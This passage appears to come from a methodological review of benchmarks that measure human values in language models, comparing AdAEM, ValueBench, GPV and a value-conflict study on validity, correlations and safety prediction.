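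The relationships between values provide a better argument for the scores' validity. *AdAEM* groups the ten values into Schwartz's broader categories, calculates rank correlations between the groups, and reports that it reproduces the expected structure more clearly than *ValueBench* does. Searching for disagreement wouldn't automatically produce this structure, although confusion between neighbouring values could again contribute to it.

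In this comparison, *AdAEM* has 12,310 questions, while the researchers list 40 for *ValueBench* and 57 for a Schwartz questionnaire. With over 200 times as many questions, its scores should be steadier under any labelling method.

The questions also differ in kind. Two graduate students rated 50 pairs of questions, each with one from *AdAEM* and one general question from Touché's collection, on a scale from 1 to 3. For how well they could bring out values, *AdAEM*'s questions averaged 2.46 and the general ones 1.87. For controversy, the averages were 2.47 and 1.88. Better questions could therefore account for part of *AdAEM*'s advantage, whatever the labelling method.

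*AdAEM* also replaces *ValueBench*'s average scores with win rates. Since the questions, the labels and the scoring all change, we can't credit the result to labelling opinions.

### GPV and *ValueBench*

In a second comparison, Ye, Xie and colleagues measured 17 models with GPV (their method of scoring opinions extracted from free text), *ValueBench*, and questionnaires on which the models rated themselves.

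They first checked the correlations between Schwartz's ten values across the models. Under GPV, neighbouring values tended to have positive correlations, while values on opposite sides of the circle had negative ones. The other two methods gave positive correlations almost everywhere. Some models rate everything highly or agree with most questions, which makes even opposing values seem positively correlated. Centring the scores didn't make the pattern match the theory.

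*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* also reports correlations for four pairs of values from different theories that ought to go together:

| Pair | Self-ratings | *ValueBench* | GPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty avoidance and discomfort with ambiguity | 0.09 | −0.17 | 0.65 |
| Individualism and self-direction | 0.21 | −0.38 | 0.61 |
| Indulgence and hedonism | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.65 |
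| Concern for others and benevolence | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.57 |

GPV has the best average, but *ValueBench* does much better on the last pair. With only 17 models, each figure is also imprecise. A measured correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.2 to 0.85.

A more basic problem with using these correlations as evidence is that ValueLlama, the model that scores the opinions, learned during training which values are related. The researchers suggest that this may explain GPV's advantage. If ValueLlama tends to mark the same sentence for both individualism and self-direction, the two scores will be correlated whatever the tested models are like.

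The researchers therefore also tested whether each method's value scores predict something outside the theory, in this case which models are safer according to SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark. Predictions from GPV's scores were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% for *ValueBench* and 56.7% for self-ratings. The results varied a lot across 30 random splits of the models, with standard deviations of 14 to 26 percentage points.

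For this test, GPV scored the models' answers to 100 prompts from the benchmark's own collection. This gave it an advantage over the questionnaires, because it could detect how a model responds to dangerous requests, which is close to what the safety score measures. A fairer test would give a stance judge the same 100 answers, or use GPV to predict safety from answers on unrelated subjects.

GPV's results for people are less impressive. On the 791 blogs, the researchers compared it with a dictionary method that counts words associated with each value. For the four broad groups of values, the two methods' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.09. With this many blogs, a correlation below about 0.07 can't be clearly distinguished from zero, and three of the four were below that. Word counts are a crude measure, as the researchers show with a blog that uses the word "friendly" about someone other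 than its author. The low correlations may therefore be due to flaws in the dictionary method, but they provide very little support for GPV.

### Self-ratings and dilemmas

The value-conflict study allows a different check on validity because it has both self-ratings and free answers from the same models. Each of the ten models rated how well 40 short descriptions of people matched its own principles, then gave 1,440 answers to prompts built on value conflicts. Together, the models gave 14,800 responses, including the ratings.

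The self-ratings and GPT-4o's scores had an average correlation of 0.87 (0.81 to 0.94 for individual models). This was calculated from the questionnaire responses, each containing a self-rating and a sentence or two explaining it. If GPT-4o received the whole response, its input included the self-rating that its score was compared with. The high correlation therefore doesn't show that a model's self-ratings predict its advice.

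Human ratings give GPT-4o's scores better support. Three students rated 150 of the responses. For how closely a response matched a value, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the students' ratings, about the same as the 0.76 between the students. For the response's attitude towards the value, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.76.

The questionnaire self-ratings and the dilemmas gave noticeably different priorities. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* measures each value relative to the model's average across all ten values. From the self-ratings to the dilemmas, tradition rose by an average of 0.78 points and benevolence by 0.64, and both rose in all ten models. Conformity fell by an average of 0.99 points and universalism by 0.53. On average, 7.8 of the ten models moved in the same direction on a given value, compared with about 6.2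 if the directions were random.

The researchers describe this as a shift from abstract ideals to practical priorities, but the two tasks also pose different questions. In the questionnaire, a model compares a person with its own operating principles, while in the dilemmas it says what other people should do. Two of the four descriptions for tradition are about religious devotion and accepting one's lot in life. A chatbot could easily say that these don't match its principles and still advise a family to keep an old custom.

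The scores also depend on the choice of dilemmas. Hedonism is paired only with conformity and tradition, so its score partly reflects how attractive those two values are in the scenarios. A different set of conflicts might produce different shifts. The results are good evidence that a questionnaire profile doesn't carry over to advice, but weaker evidence about which values models prioritize in general.

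### Stances and opinions in the same responses

Neither the main text nor the evaluation appendix of the 2025 *AdAEM* preprint compares stance labels with opinion labels on the same responses. GPV's comparison with *ValueBench* comes closer, since it compares opinions from free text with stances, but the researchers used different questions for the two methods.

*AdAEM*'s existing responses would provide half of the data, because each already contains a stance and three opinions. Researchers could add answers to *ValueBench*'s questions and label both sets both ways, which would separate the effect of the questions from that of the labels. They could then check which scores best predict what the models recommend in the value-conflict study's dilemmas.

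The result may well depend on the questions. Scoring *AdAEM*'s questions by stance requires deciding which value a "yes" supports, and for a question like the one about overtime there is no good answer. *ValueBench*'s questions are instead hard to score by presence. "Should I keep to a clearly structured way of life?" already mentions structure, so most answers will discuss it, and a label that records only whether they do will hardly distinguish the models that recommend structure from those that don't.
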